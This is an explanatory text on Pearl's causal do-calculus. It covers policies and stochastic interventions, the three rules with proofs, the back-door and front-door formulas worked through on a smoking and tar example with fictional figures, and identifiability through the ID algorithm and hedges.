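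If the hospital also provides aftercare for everybody, the factors for treatment and aftercare both disappear from the product, leaving P(z) × P(y | aftercare, z). The probability of recovery is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80. If the hospital treats everybody and cancels all aftercare, the probability is 0.60, the same as with no treatment.

### Policies

Hospitals rarely treat everybody or nobody. A policy X = g(Z) makes treatment depend on something the doctors observe, such as severity. To find its effect, split the patients by the value of Z:

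P(y | do(X = g(Z))) = the sum over z of P(y | do(X = g(Z)), z) × P(z | do(X = g(Z))).

Among patients with Z = z, the policy just sets X to the value g(z), so the first term equals P(y | do(x), z) with x = g(z). In the second term, the policy cannot change how many patients have each value of Z, provided that Z is not a descendant of X, so this term is simply P(z). The effect of the policy is therefore

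the sum over z of P(y | do(X = g(z)), z) × P(z).

Under the policy "treat only the severe", severe patients recover with probability 0.5 and mild ones, now untreated, with probability 0.8. The overall probability of recovery is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.

A stochastic policy sets X to x with a probability P*(x | z) that the policy-maker chooses. Its effect is the average of P(y | do(x), z), weighted by P*(x | z) × P(z). In the product formula, P*(x | z) replaces the old factor for X, so a fixed action is the special case in which the new factor is always 0 or 1. A stochastic policy still replaces one function with another. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) explains that the new function has its own random input. For instance, to treat 80 percent of severe patients, one could draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each and treat those with a number below 0.8.

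| Regime | Severe patients treated | Mild patients treated | Recovery among all patients | Recovery among treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 80% | 20% | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Treat everybody | 100% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Treat only the severe | 100% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Treat only the mild | 0% | 100% | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Double everyone's odds of treatment | 89% | 33% | 0.66 | 0.61 |

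Treatment adds 0.1 to anyone's probability of recovery, so the overall recovery rate depends only on how many patients receive it. Four of the regimes treat half the patients, and all four give an overall rate of 0.65. But the rate among treated patients ranges from 0.50 to 0.90, depending on which patients are treated. Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, warn against confusing the two quantities. They are equal under a fixed action, because everybody gets the same value of X, but generally differ under a policy.

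The coin toss is a randomised trial. The recovery rate among patients who got the treatment is 0.70, exactly the rate if everybody were treated, and is of more interest than the overall rate of 0.65. In the graph for the trial, no arrow runs from severity to treatment, so knowing whether a patient was treated no longer gives information about severity. The probability of recovery is therefore the same whether we see that a patient got the treatment or give it ourselves.

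In 2019, Edward Kennedy proposed policies like the one in the last row. They multiply each patient's odds of treatment by a fixed number and otherwise leave the doctors' preferences unchanged. Patients who never get the treatment under usual practice would not get it under such a policy either, so we can estimate the policy's effect without records of them being treated.

### Policies that add arrows

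A fixed action only removes arrows from the graph, but a policy can also add them. Correa and Bareinboim describe a school where students choose whether to attend after-hours tutoring, and the more motivated ones tend to go. The school considers making tutoring compulsory for students with low grades and closing it to everyone else. This policy would replace the arrow from motivation to tutoring with one from previous grades to tutoring. *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to delete the old arrows into X, add an arrow from each variable the new policy uses, and check that the resulting graph has no loop.

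A loop would arise if the policy depended on a descendant of X. Suppose the treatment always makes the next day's blood test normal, and without treatment the test is always abnormal. A hospital could not follow the rule "treat today exactly those patients whose test tomorrow will be abnormal". If it treats a patient, the test will be normal and the rule says not to treat, while if it withholds treatment, the test will be abnormal and the rule requires treatment, so the equations have no solution. In less extreme cases they may have one, but it would still be wrong to use P(z) as the distribution of Z under the policy, as the derivation did, because the policy changes that distribution.

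A plan with several actions seems to run into this problem, since a doctor may base the second dose on a test that the first dose has affected. Pearl answered a reader's question about such plans in *Identifying conditional plans* (2006). An action never changes the observation that guides it, because the observation comes first, and the notation P(y | do(x), z) already covers changes that earlier actions have caused. If z stands for the test results and xz for the doses that the plan prescribes given those results, the effect of the plan is

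the sum over z of P(y | do(xz), z) × P(z | do(xz)).

This formula differs from the one for a single action only in its weights. Suppose 60 percent of patients would have an abnormal test if they got no first dose, and 30 percent would if they got one. A plan that gives everyone the first dose, and a second to anyone with an abnormal test, then gives the second dose to 30 percent of patients.

### Actions with preconditions

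Planning systems such as STRIPS describe actions that work only under certain conditions. Pearl treats such an action as a policy. If the condition holds, the action sets X to x; otherwise, X follows its usual causes. The policy must therefore depend on both the condition and the old parents of X.

Suppose a specialist who orders treatment for every patient is on duty 60 percent of days, and the roster is unrelated to how ill the patients are. On other days the doctors decide as usual. The probability of recovery is 0.70 on the specialist's days and 0.65 on the others, so the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.68.

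Some actions destroy their own preconditions. For example, giving a patient the last dose in the cupboard uses up the stock that the treatment requires. A single variable for the stock would be both a cause and an effect of the treatment, so the graph needs separate variables for the stock before and after treatment.

### Why policies need more information

All these results depend on P(y | do(x), z), the effect of the action among patients with a particular value of Z. This can be harder to obtain than the effect on all patients. Pearl notes that anyone who can compute the effect of every policy based on Z can also compute the effect of a fixed action, by choosing a policy that ignores Z. The reverse does not hold, because conditioning on Z may open a blocked path.

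Suppose that people who live near a hospital are more likely to come for a check-up and, later, to get a treatment. People who look after their health are also more likely to come for the check-up, and more likely to recover. The hospital records neither where people live nor how they look after themselves, and nothing else connects treatment with recovery except the treatment's own effect. The path between them through the check-up is

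treatment ← living nearby → check-up ← healthy habits → recovery.

The check-up is a collider, so the path is blocked, and comparing all treated patients with all untreated ones gives the correct effect of treating everybody. Suppose the hospital then wants to predict the results of treating only those who came for the check-up. Among these people, the treated ones are more likely to live nearby. Living nearby helps explain why they came, so they are less likely to have healthy habits. Comparing treated with untreated patients in this group would therefore make the treatment look worse than it is, and no calculation from the hospital's records can correct the error.

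## The three rules of the calculus

The post-intervention formula requires the probability of every variable given its parents, except for the variables that the action sets, so the hospital's records are not enough to apply it if they omit severity.

Pearl expected such gaps to be common. People who build a causal model may lack the patience or knowledge to supply every probability it needs, and they may not know how to measure a variable such as "life style" or "attitude". They can often still draw the arrows, which are all the three rules require. If the rules turn P(y | do(x)) into an expression with no "do" and only measured variables, the effect is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the available probabilities determine it uniquely.

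One could instead write out the full formula, including the hidden variables, and try to eliminate them by algebra. In his reply to Robins in *Biometrika*, Pearl wrote that he knew of no systematic way to do this. The rules avoid this difficulty because the hidden variables appear in the graph but not in the expressions.

### Cutting arrows into and out of a variable

Each rule's condition is a d-separation test on a copy of the graph with some arrows removed. The severity example shows the two ways of removing arrows. Its graph has the arrows severity → treatment, severity → recovery and treatment → recovery.

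Cutting the arrows *into* treatment leaves treatment → recovery ← severity. This is the graph of the hospital after somebody has set the treatment from outside.

Cutting the arrows *out of* treatment leaves treatment ← severity → recovery. This removes the treatment's own effects, so any path still open between treatment and recovery must come from something else, here the confounder, severity. The resulting graph doesn't describe any action. Pearl marks the removal of arrows into a variable with a bar above its letter, and the removal of arrows out of it with a bar below.

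The rules involve four sets of variables with no members in common. Y is the outcome, X contains the variables that an action has already set, W contains other variables that somebody has observed, and Z contains the variables whose role the rule changes. X and W may be empty. The expression P(y | do(x), z, w) means

P(y, z, w | do(x)) / P(z, w | do(x)),

so z and w are observations of the world as it is once the action has set X to x.

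### Rule 1: adding or dropping an observation

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph with the arrows into X cut.

Suppose the barometer has an alarm that sounds exactly when the needle reads low. On an ordinary day, hearing the alarm raises the probability of a storm from 0.31 to 0.72. If someone has pushed the needle down, the alarm gives no information about the weather. Pushing the needle cuts the arrow from pressure to the reading, which leaves no path between the alarm and the storm, so Rule 1 allows us to ignore the alarm.

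After the action do(x), the disturbances in the remaining functions are still independent of one another. The result is therefore another causal model, whose graph is the original with the arrows into X removed. D-separation implies independence in every such model, so Y is independent of Z given X and W after the action, which proves the equation.

### Rule 2: exchanging an action for an observation

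P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph with the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z cut.

Under this condition, setting Z to z and observing that Z equals z have the same implications for Y. With the arrows out of Z removed, every remaining path from Z begins with an arrow into Z. Pearl calls these back-door paths. In the hospital example, the path treatment ← severity → recovery is open until we observe severity, which blocks it, so the rule applies only when severity is observed.

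We can prove the rule by giving Z a regime variable F. On the left-hand side of the equation, F is do(z), which makes Z = z certain, so also conditioning on Z = z changes nothing. The right-hand side conditions on Z = z too, but there F is idle. The two sides are therefore equal if F is independent of Y given Z, X and W.

Every path from F to Y begins F → Z. If it continues along an arrow out of Z, then Z is the middle of a chain, and knowing Z blocks the path. If it continues along an arrow into Z, then Z is a collider, and knowing Z opens the path at that point. But the rest of the path is a back-door path from Z to Y, which X and W block by the rule's condition.

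Z is unknown in the test but known in the proof. Knowing Z could open a collider further along the back-door path if that collider is a cause of Z. But then a more direct back-door path runs from Z up to the collider and on to Y, and that path would already be open in the test.

### Rule 3: adding or dropping an action

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph with the arrows into X and the arrows into Z(W) cut. Z(W) contains the members of Z that are not ancestors of anything in W once the arrows into X are gone. (An ancestor of a variable is any variable that has it as a descendant.)

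Under this condition, forcing Z to a value makes no difference to Y. For example, pushing the barometer's needle does not change the probability of a storm.

The proof again compares F = do(z) with F = idle, but now Z is not among the variables known on both sides. Suppose Z is a single variable. If a path from F continues along an arrow out of Z, nothing blocks it at Z, so X and W must block it later. From Z onward, the path uses no arrow into Z, so this part remains when the test removes those arrows, and the test checks whether X and W block it.

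If the path continues along an arrow into Z, then Z is a collider. When W contains no descendant of Z, the collider blocks the path, and the test can cut the arrows into Z. When W does contain a descendant of Z, observing W opens the path at Z. The test must then keep the arrows into Z to show whether something blocks the path further on.

If Z contains several variables, an open path from one of their regime variables may run through the others. On any such path, the part from the member of Z nearest to Y up to Y itself, joined to that member's own regime variable, forms a shorter open path that avoids the rest of Z. The argument for a single variable then applies to this shorter path. David Galles worked out the proof for this case, and Pearl printed it in the *Biometrika* appendix. Tucci's *Introduction to Judea Pearl's Do-Calculus* (2013) gives a slightly different version.

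### Why Rule 3 has a proviso

The barometer with the alarm shows what goes wrong if one ignores the restriction to Z(W). Its graph is

alarm ← reading ← pressure → storm.

Someone pushes the needle down and the alarm sounds. The probability of a storm is 0.31, because neither event is evidence about the pressure. Suppose an analyst cuts the arrow into the reading without checking for the proviso. The reading and the storm are then unconnected, so the analyst drops the action and writes

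P(storm | do(reading low), alarm) = P(storm | alarm) = 0.72.

Dropping the action is a mistake because it changes what the alarm is evidence for. If nobody touched the needle, we can infer from the alarm that the pressure is probably low, but if somebody pushed it, we learn only that they did. The proviso keeps the arrow into the reading because the reading is an ancestor of the alarm. This leaves the path reading ← pressure → storm open, so Rule 3 doesn't apply.

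Applying the rules in another order gives the right answer. Rule 1 first removes the alarm, leaving P(storm | do(reading low)). No observation remains, so the proviso no longer exempts the arrow into the reading from deletion, and Rule 3 reduces the expression to P(storm) = 0.31.

### How the rules are related

Rule 1 is redundant. Huang and Valtorta (2006), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, derive it from the other two. Cutting more arrows can only remove paths, so whenever the condition for Rule 1 holds, the conditions for Rules 2 and 3 hold as well. Rule 2 then turns the observation z into the action do(z), and Rule 3 deletes the action:

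P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w).

Their paper also proves that the rules are complete, in the sense that they can derive every identifiable effect.

The cut graphs in Rules 2 and 3 serve only to test whether F is independent of Y. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) omits them and states the rules as independences involving regime variables, from which the equations follow immediately. *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019) uses a similar form to prove versions of the rules for graphs with cycles, replacing d-separation with a modified separation test.

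Each condition is sufficient for its equation, but the equation can hold by coincidence when the condition fails. In their comment on Pearl's *Biometrika* paper, Fienberg, Glymour and Spirtes noted that whenever a condition fails, some distribution that fits the graph violates the equation. They added that the conditions are necessary if the distribution is faithful.

For this to be true, faithfulness has to cover the regime variables too. In the example with mild, moderate and severe cases, seeing and doing agreed by coincidence even though the hospital's own distribution was faithful. If we add F to that example, recovery is independent of F given treatment. The graph doesn't imply this independence, so the enlarged distribution is unfaithful.

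### The back-door formula

Together the rules justify the commonest way of estimating an effect from records, which is to compare like with like. A set S of measured variables satisfies the *back-door criterion* for the effect of X on Y if

- no member of S is a descendant of X, and
- S blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

The derivation starts by splitting the cases by the value of S, which is ordinary probability theory:

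P(y | do(x)) = the sum over s of P(y | do(x), s) × P(s | do(x)).

Rule 3 gives P(s | do(x)) = P(s). Once the arrows into X are cut, every path from X to S begins with an arrow out of X. Since S contains no descendants of X, the path must reverse direction at a collider. Nothing is observed in this term, so the collider blocks the path.

By Rule 2, P(y | do(x), s) = P(y | x, s), because cutting the arrows out of X leaves only back-door paths, and S blocks them. The result is the back-door formula:

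P(y | do(x)) = the sum over s of P(y | x, s) × P(s).

If S consists of the parents of X, this is the formula from the severity example. The advantage of the criterion is that other sets may do equally well when nobody has measured the parents. Suppose that worried patients are more likely to ask for a treatment and also eat better beforehand, and that worry affects recovery only through diet:

treatment ← worry → diet → recovery.

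The hospital did not record who was worried, but it asked about diet before the treatment. Diet blocks the back-door path, so comparing treated and untreated patients with the same diet, and averaging over diets, gives the correct effect.

The ban on descendants matters just as much. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, consider a drug that changes patients' blood pressure, which in turn affects their recovery. If researchers compare only patients with the same blood pressure at the end of the study, they leave out the drug's effect through blood pressure. Nothing in this example influences who takes the drug, so S should be the empty set, and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x).

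Statisticians already used the formula. To justify it, they asked whether, given S, treatment was independent of the results each patient would have had with and without it. In 1983 Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin called a condition of this kind ignorability. Pearl's criterion replaces that difficult judgement with an inspection of the graph, but it doesn't make the underlying assumption any more likely to hold. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth remarked in their comment on Pearl's paper that epidemiologists hesitate to call a risk factor a cause because they doubt that they have measured every common cause.

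### Smoking, tar and a hidden genotype

Pearl's main example is a case in which no measured set satisfies the back-door criterion. X is smoking, Y is lung cancer and Z is tar in the lungs. An unmeasured genotype may cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine, a theory that Pearl attributes to the tobacco industry. The graph has two routes from smoking to cancer:

smoking → tar → cancer

smoking ← genotype → cancer

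Nobody has measured the genotype, so the path through it can't be blocked. Tar can't serve as S either, because it is a descendant of smoking. Pearl instead derives the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer, then combines them.

**Smoking on tar.** By Rule 2,

P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x).

Removing the arrow out of smoking leaves only one path from smoking to tar: smoking ← genotype → cancer ← tar. This path is blocked because cancer is a collider on it and is not observed.

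**Tar on cancer.** There is a back-door path here, tar ← smoking ← genotype → cancer. Smoking blocks it and is not a descendant of tar, so smoking can play the part of S. In full, splitting by smoking status gives

P(y | do(z)) = the sum over x' of P(y | x', do(z)) × P(x' | do(z)).

Rule 3 turns P(x' | do(z)) into P(x'), since putting tar into people's lungs doesn't change whether they smoke. Rule 2 turns P(y | x', do(z)) into P(y | x', z). Therefore

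P(y | do(z)) = the sum over x' of P(y | x', z) × P(x').

The prime distinguishes x', which runs over smokers and non-smokers alike, from x, the value that an action imposes.

**Smoking on cancer.** Splitting by tar gives

P(y | do(x)) = the sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x)).

The second factor is P(z | x), as above. The first still contains do(x), and no rule removes it directly. Rule 2 can't turn do(x) into x, because the path through the genotype is open. Rule 3 can't delete do(x) either, because smoking is an ancestor of tar, which is observed. The proviso therefore keeps the arrow from genotype to smoking, and the same path stays open.

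Pearl's solution is to add a second action in order to get rid of the first. By Rule 2,

P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), do(z)),

because cutting the arrows into smoking and out of tar leaves tar and cancer unconnected. Now tar is set and no longer merely observed, so the proviso doesn't apply, and Rule 3 deletes do(x):

P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(z)).

With the arrows into both smoking and tar cut, smoking has no connection to anything. In plain terms, if somebody fixes the amount of tar in a person's lungs, making that person smoke has no further effect on cancer. Substituting the earlier results gives

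P(y | do(x)) = the sum over z of P(z | x) × [the sum over x' of P(y | x', z) × P(x')].

This is the *front-door formula*. Every probability in it concerns only smoking, tar and cancer, all of which researchers can measure.

A direct calculation with the genotype, u, confirms the result. The post-intervention formula gives the probability of cancer when tar is set to z as the sum over u of P(y | z, u) × P(u). Among people with the same smoking status, tar is independent of genotype, so P(y | x', z) is the sum over u of P(y | z, u) × P(u | x'). Averaging this over smokers and non-smokers, weighted by P(x'), replaces P(u | x') with P(u). The average therefore equals the post-intervention probability and can be computed without observing the genotype.

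Most writers on experiments had advised against using measurements that the treatment affects, and Pearl cites Cox's 1958 textbook as an example. The blood pressure case shows why. The front-door formula is an exception because it uses tar to divide the effect of smoking into two parts and estimates each separately, rather than comparing smokers and non-smokers who have the same amount of tar.

### The formula with numbers

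*Lies, Damned Lies, and Causal Inference* reproduces a table of fictional data from Pearl's textbook *Causality*:

| Group | Share of population | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers without tar | 47.5% | 10% |
| Non-smokers with tar | 2.5% | 5% |
| Smokers without tar | 2.5% | 90% |
| Smokers with tar | 47.5% | 85% |

Half the population smokes, and 95 percent of smokers have tar in their lungs, compared with 5 percent of non-smokers. Smoking appears to greatly increase the risk of cancer, since the observed risk is 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.8525 for smokers and 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0975 for non-smokers.

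The front-door formula gives a different picture. If everyone had tar in their lungs, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.45. If nobody did, it would be 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.50. Therefore

P(cancer | do(smoking)) = 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.4525

P(cancer | do(no smoking)) = 0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.4975.

On these figures smoking slightly protects against cancer. Pearl made them up to favour the genotype theory, and expected real data to refute it.

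It is easier to see how this can happen with a specific genotype in mind. Suppose half the population carries it, and that all carriers smoke and nobody else does. The rows for smokers in the table then describe carriers, and the risks under the two interventions are:

| | Everyone smokes | Nobody smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.8525 | 0.8975 |
| Non-carriers | 0.0525 | 0.0975 |
| Whole population | 0.4525 | 0.4975 |

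Carriers have a high risk whether they smoke or not, and tar lowers everyone's risk by 0.05. The large observed difference between smokers and non-smokers comes entirely from the genotype.

With these figures, ignoring the proviso in Rule 3 would reverse the correct conclusion. One could then delete do(x) from P(y | do(x), z) and use P(y | z), the observed risk at each level of tar. That risk is 0.81 with tar and 0.14 without, so the calculated risk under intervention would be about 0.78 for smoking and 0.17 for not smoking. The error arises because, without intervention, tar is evidence of the genotype.

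The formula doesn't always show that smoking lowers the risk of cancer. The example in *front door criterion* (2025) uses the same table with "cancer" and "no cancer" exchanged. Cancer is then much less common among smokers than non-smokers, 0.1475 against 0.9025, but according to the formula smoking raises the risk from 0.5025 to 0.5475.

These estimates can be sensitive to a few cases. The formula gives the rare non-smokers with tar as much weight as the far more numerous smokers with tar. In a study of 4,000 people with the proportions above, 100 non-smokers would have tar, and five of them would have cancer. Eleven more cancers among those 100 would make smoking look harmful. If no non-smoker had tar, the formula would be unusable. Pearl mentions the more general limitation that his derivations assume a sample so large that chance variation doesn't matter.

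### What the result assumes

The front-door formula holds for any variable Z, or set of variables, that meets three conditions:

- Z lies on every route along the arrows from X to Y.
- No back-door path between X and Z is open.
- X blocks every back-door path between Z and Y.

The first condition means that smoking causes cancer only through tar, and it is the hardest to believe. Cigarette smoke also contains carcinogenic gases, which may do damage without leaving tar. Even if smoking caused cancer only through tar, recording just whether tar is present might be too coarse. Smokers with tar may have more of it than non-smokers with tar, and smoking would then affect cancer through a difference that the data don't record.

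The data can't settle whether the condition holds. Any table of smoking, tar and cancer fits Pearl's graph, since one can always suppose that the genotype coincides with smoking, as in the example above. Every such table also fits a graph with no genotype and an extra arrow from smoking straight to cancer. Under that second graph nothing confounds smoking with cancer, so the effects of intervening equal the observed risks:

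| Assumed graph | Risk if everyone smokes | Risk if nobody smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden genotype, smoking acts only through tar | 0.4525 | 0.4975 |
| No genotype, smoking also acts directly | 0.8525 | 0.0975 |

So the same data support a slight benefit or enormous harm, depending on which arrows one leaves out.

The second condition is also doubtful. Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin, commenting on Pearl's paper, pointed out that smokers may be more likely to live in cities, where they breathe tar from pollution, or to spend time with other smokers and inhale their smoke. Tar is then more common among smokers for reasons other than their own smoking, and P(z | do(x)) does not equal P(z | x). They complained that Pearl had named the absence of a direct effect as the only proviso. Pearl apologised for the terse summary but replied that the graph displays six provisions, and that a missing arrow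 is hard to overlook. His 1994 paper offers a partial remedy. If experiments have established the effects of smoking on tar and of tar on cancer, one can still combine them when smoking and tar have a common cause.

The third condition fails if something other than smoking makes both tar and cancer more likely. The genotype itself might do so, for instance by slowing the rate at which the lungs clear tar. Paul Rosenbaum's comment describes a drug trial in which a failure of this kind would have been misleading. The Coronary Drug Project randomly assigned patients either clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats, or a placebo. Five years later, 15 percent of the patients who took their clofibrate reliably had died, compared with 25 percent of those who did not. Rosenbaum drew the graph

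assigned drug → amount taken → survival

and argued that Pearl's theorem would then suggest that clofibrate prolongs life. But the placebo group had almost the same pattern, with 15 percent of the reliable patients dead and 28 percent of the others, and total mortality in the two groups was similar. Patients who take their pills as instructed evidently differ from the rest in other ways that help them survive.

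Pearl answered that Rosenbaum had drawn the wrong graph. It leaves out the common causes of taking the drug and surviving, and the theorem doesn't apply once they are included. This defence of the theorem is fair, but the trial's placebo group revealed the missing causes, and a survey of smokers has no placebo group. Cox and Wermuth thought that situations where one could assume the front-door conditions with any confidence "seem likely to be exceptional", and for smoking and tar, at least, their doubt seems justified.

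## Which effects the calculus can derive

In the smoking example, Pearl had to add an action to an expression before he could remove one. Someone who misses that step gets stuck and can't tell whether the effect is impossible to derive or merely hard. *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) also notes that the rules alone don't show how to reach a formula, even when one exists. Showing that no derivation is possible requires a definition of identifiability that doesn't mention the rules.

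Huang and Valtorta call P(y | do(x)) identifiable from a graph if any two causal models with that graph and the same positive distribution over the observed variables also give the same P(y | do(x)). Finding two such models that give different values for an effect therefore proves that it is not identifiable.

### A hidden common cause

Suppose X causes Y, and a hidden fair coin affects both. X always copies the coin. Here are two ways in which Y might work:

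- Y copies X.
- Y copies the coin.

Both fit the graph, because an arrow allows an influence without requiring one. In either case, X and Y are both 1 half the time and both 0 the other half. But setting X to 1 makes Y certain to be 1 if Y copies X, and leaves that probability at 0.5 if Y copies the coin.

The definition requires positive probabilities, so suppose Y is copied incorrectly 10 percent of the time. In both models, X and Y are both 1 with probability 0.45 and both 0 with probability 0.45, and each of the two ways they can differ has probability 0.05. But P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9 in one model and 0.5 in the other, and no amount of observational data on X and Y can show which model is correct. Pearl noted in 1994 that there is no general way to compute P(y | do(x)) from observations when a graph contains this pattern, an arrow from X to Y together with a hidden common cause.

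The data still limit the effect. On half of all occasions X would have been 1 anyway, so setting it to 1 changes nothing there, and X and Y are both 1 on 45 percent of all occasions. On the other half, the data don't show what Y would have been if X had been set to 1. Y could be 1 on none of those occasions or on all of them, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) lies between 0.45 and 0.95. The width of this range equals the share of occasions on which X would not have been 1, so the range is narrow for an action that usually happens anyway. Experiments can also limit effects that none of them measured directly, and *A Characterization of Interventional Distributions in Semi-Markovian Causal Models* (Tian, Kang and Pearl, 2006) derives inequalities that give such limits.

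For some distributions the upper and lower bounds coincide. Suppose a coin assigns patients to a treatment, and a hidden trait may influence both whether they comply and whether they recover. The effect of the treatment is not identifiable from this graph, because patients may ignore the coin. But if the records show that everybody complied, the bounds meet at the recovery rate of the treated patients. This is possible because non-identifiability is a property of the graph. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) points out that it can be proved with two models that have different treatment effects but the same observed distribution, which need not be the distribution a researcher has.

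### Joint actions and joint effects

Pearl also described a graph without that pattern in which an effect is still not identifiable:

X → Y1 → Z ← Y2

One hidden coin, A, affects X and Y2, and another, B, affects Y1 and Y2. The effect of X on Y1 alone is P(y1 | x). X has no effect on Y2, so P(y2 | do(x)) = P(y2). But neither the joint probability P(y1, y2 | do(x)) nor P(z | do(x)) is identifiable.

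Two models show why. In both, X copies A, and Z is 1 exactly when Y1 and Y2 match.

- **Parity model:** Y1 is 1 if exactly one of X and B is 1. Y2 is 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1.
- **Copying model:** Y1 and Y2 both copy B.

When nobody interferes, X equals A, so Y1 and Y2 always match in the parity model. Their shared value is 1 half the time, whatever X is, just as in the copying model. Setting X breaks its connection with A. Y1 and Y2 then match only half the time in the parity model, so Z is 1 with probability 0.5, while in the copying model Z is still certain to be 1. Occasional errors in Y1, Y2 and Z would make every observed probability positive, but the probability of Z after setting X would still differ between the two models.

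If somebody sets Y2 as well as X, the effect on Z becomes identifiable:

P(z | do(x), do(y2)) = the sum over y1 of P(z | x, y1, y2) × P(y1 | x).

It no longer matters how Y1 and Y2 vary together, because Y2 is constant. A joint action can therefore be easier to evaluate than one of its parts. Pearl says James Robins pointed this out to him. Pearl conjectured that if the effect of each single action on an outcome is identifiable, so is the effect of any combination of them. The conjecture is true, and the later work on hedges makes it easy to prove.

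### An algorithm that finds the formula

In 1994 Pearl called his rules "sound (and possibly complete)". They are sound because every equation they produce is true. In 2006 two teams independently published proofs that the rules are also complete, meaning that they can derive every identifiable effect. One proof was by Huang and Valtorta, and the other was by Shpitser and Pearl, in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*. Both teams started from an algorithm that Jin Tian and Pearl had developed a few years earlier.

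The algorithm divides the observed variables into *confounded components*. Two variables belong to the same component if they share a hidden cause, or if they are linked by a chain of variables, each of which shares a hidden cause with the next. In the smoking graph, smoking and cancer form one component because the genotype is a hidden cause of both, and tar forms another. In the two-coin graph, X, Y1 and Y2 form one component and Z forms another.

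For any set S of observed variables, let Q[S] be the probability of S when somebody sets all the other observed variables. The algorithm has two operations for getting one Q from another.

- **Dropping:** If some variables in S have no effects on the rest of S, summing over their values gives Q for the rest.
- **Splitting:** Q[S] is the product of the Qs of its confounded components, and each of these can be computed from Q[S].

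The chain rule, applied with causes ordered before effects, splits the full distribution into factors. In the smoking example, with x for smoking, z for tar and y for cancer, this gives P(x) × P(z | x) × P(y | x, z). Collecting the factors for each component gives Q[tar] = P(z | x) and Q[smoking, cancer] = P(x) × P(y | x, z).

To find P(y | do(x)), the algorithm removes X from the graph and keeps only Y and the variables that still affect it. It splits this set into components. Each lies inside a component of the original graph, whose Q is already known. The algorithm then tries to reduce the larger component to the smaller one by alternately dropping variables and splitting what remains.

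With smoking removed, tar and cancer share no hidden cause, so the algorithm needs Q[tar] and Q[cancer]. It already has Q[tar]. Once somebody has set the tar, smoking has no effect on cancer, so the algorithm can drop smoking from Q[smoking, cancer] by summing over it:

Q[cancer] = the sum over x' of P(x') × P(y | x', z).

Multiplying by P(z | x) and summing over tar gives the front-door formula, without anyone having to think of adding an action.

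In the graph with two coins, the algorithm must compute Q[Y1, Y2] from Q[X, Y1, Y2]. It can't drop X, which affects Y1, and it can't split the set, because hidden causes connect all three variables, so it fails. If the action sets Y2 as well as X, the algorithm needs only Q[Y1]. It can drop Y2, which has no effect on X or Y1. X and Y1 were in the same component only because each shared a hidden cause with Y2, so dropping Y2 separates them, and Q[Y1] is P(y1 | x).

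The order of the steps doesn't matter. In *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, Shpitser (2023) explains that each step in a modern version of the algorithm only removes arrows, and removing an arrow never rules out another step. The algorithm therefore never has to backtrack, and it is fast even on large graphs.

### Why the algorithm needs only the three rules

Huang and Valtorta proved that both operations follow from Rules 2 and 3 and ordinary probability theory. For dropping, suppose V has no effect on the variables W, and somebody has set all the others, R. Then

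the sum over v of P(w, v | do(r)) = P(w | do(r)) = P(w | do(r), do(v)).

The first step is ordinary summation. The second uses Rule 3 to insert an action on V, which does not affect W. The left-hand side is now a sum over Q[W, V], and the right-hand side is Q[W].

The proof for splitting adds one variable at a time, with causes before effects. Let V be the latest variable and H the ones before it. By the chain rule,

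P(h, v | do(r)) = P(v | h, do(r)) × P(h | do(r)).

Rule 3 inserts do(v) into the last factor, since V comes after everything in H. That turns the factor into Q[H], which earlier stages of the proof have already split. In the other factor, Rule 2 can replace observations of variables outside V's component with actions, because no chain of hidden causes connects those variables to V. Rule 3 then makes it possible to combine V with the rest of its component.

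Every successful run of the algorithm can therefore be rewritten as a derivation with Pearl's rules. Huang and Valtorta don't claim that such a derivation would be easy to follow.

### Hedges

It remains to show that the algorithm fails only when the effect is not identifiable. When it fails, it has a set of variables that it can neither drop from nor split, and inside it the smaller set that it was trying to reach. Shpitser and Pearl named such a pair a *hedge*. In outline, a hedge for the effect of an action on Y consists of two sets of observed variables, one inside the other, such that

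- hidden common causes connect all the members of each set,
- the outer set contains at least one variable that the action sets, and the inner set contains none,
- in both sets, the arrows lead from every member to the same final variables, and
- these final variables are either part of Y or affect Y by a route that the action doesn't cut.

For X → Y with a hidden common cause, the outer set is {X, Y} and the inner set is {Y}. In the graph with two coins, the outer and inner sets are {X, Y1, Y2} and {Y1, Y2}.

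Any hedge can be used to build two models that match on the data but differ on the effect. Shpitser and Pearl's *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, also from 2006, summarises the method. All hidden variables in both models are fair coins. In one model, each variable is 1 if an odd number of its parents are 1, counting hidden parents. The other model is the same, except that the variables in the inner set are not influenced by the rest of the outer set or by the coins they share with it. The parity and copying models above are an example.

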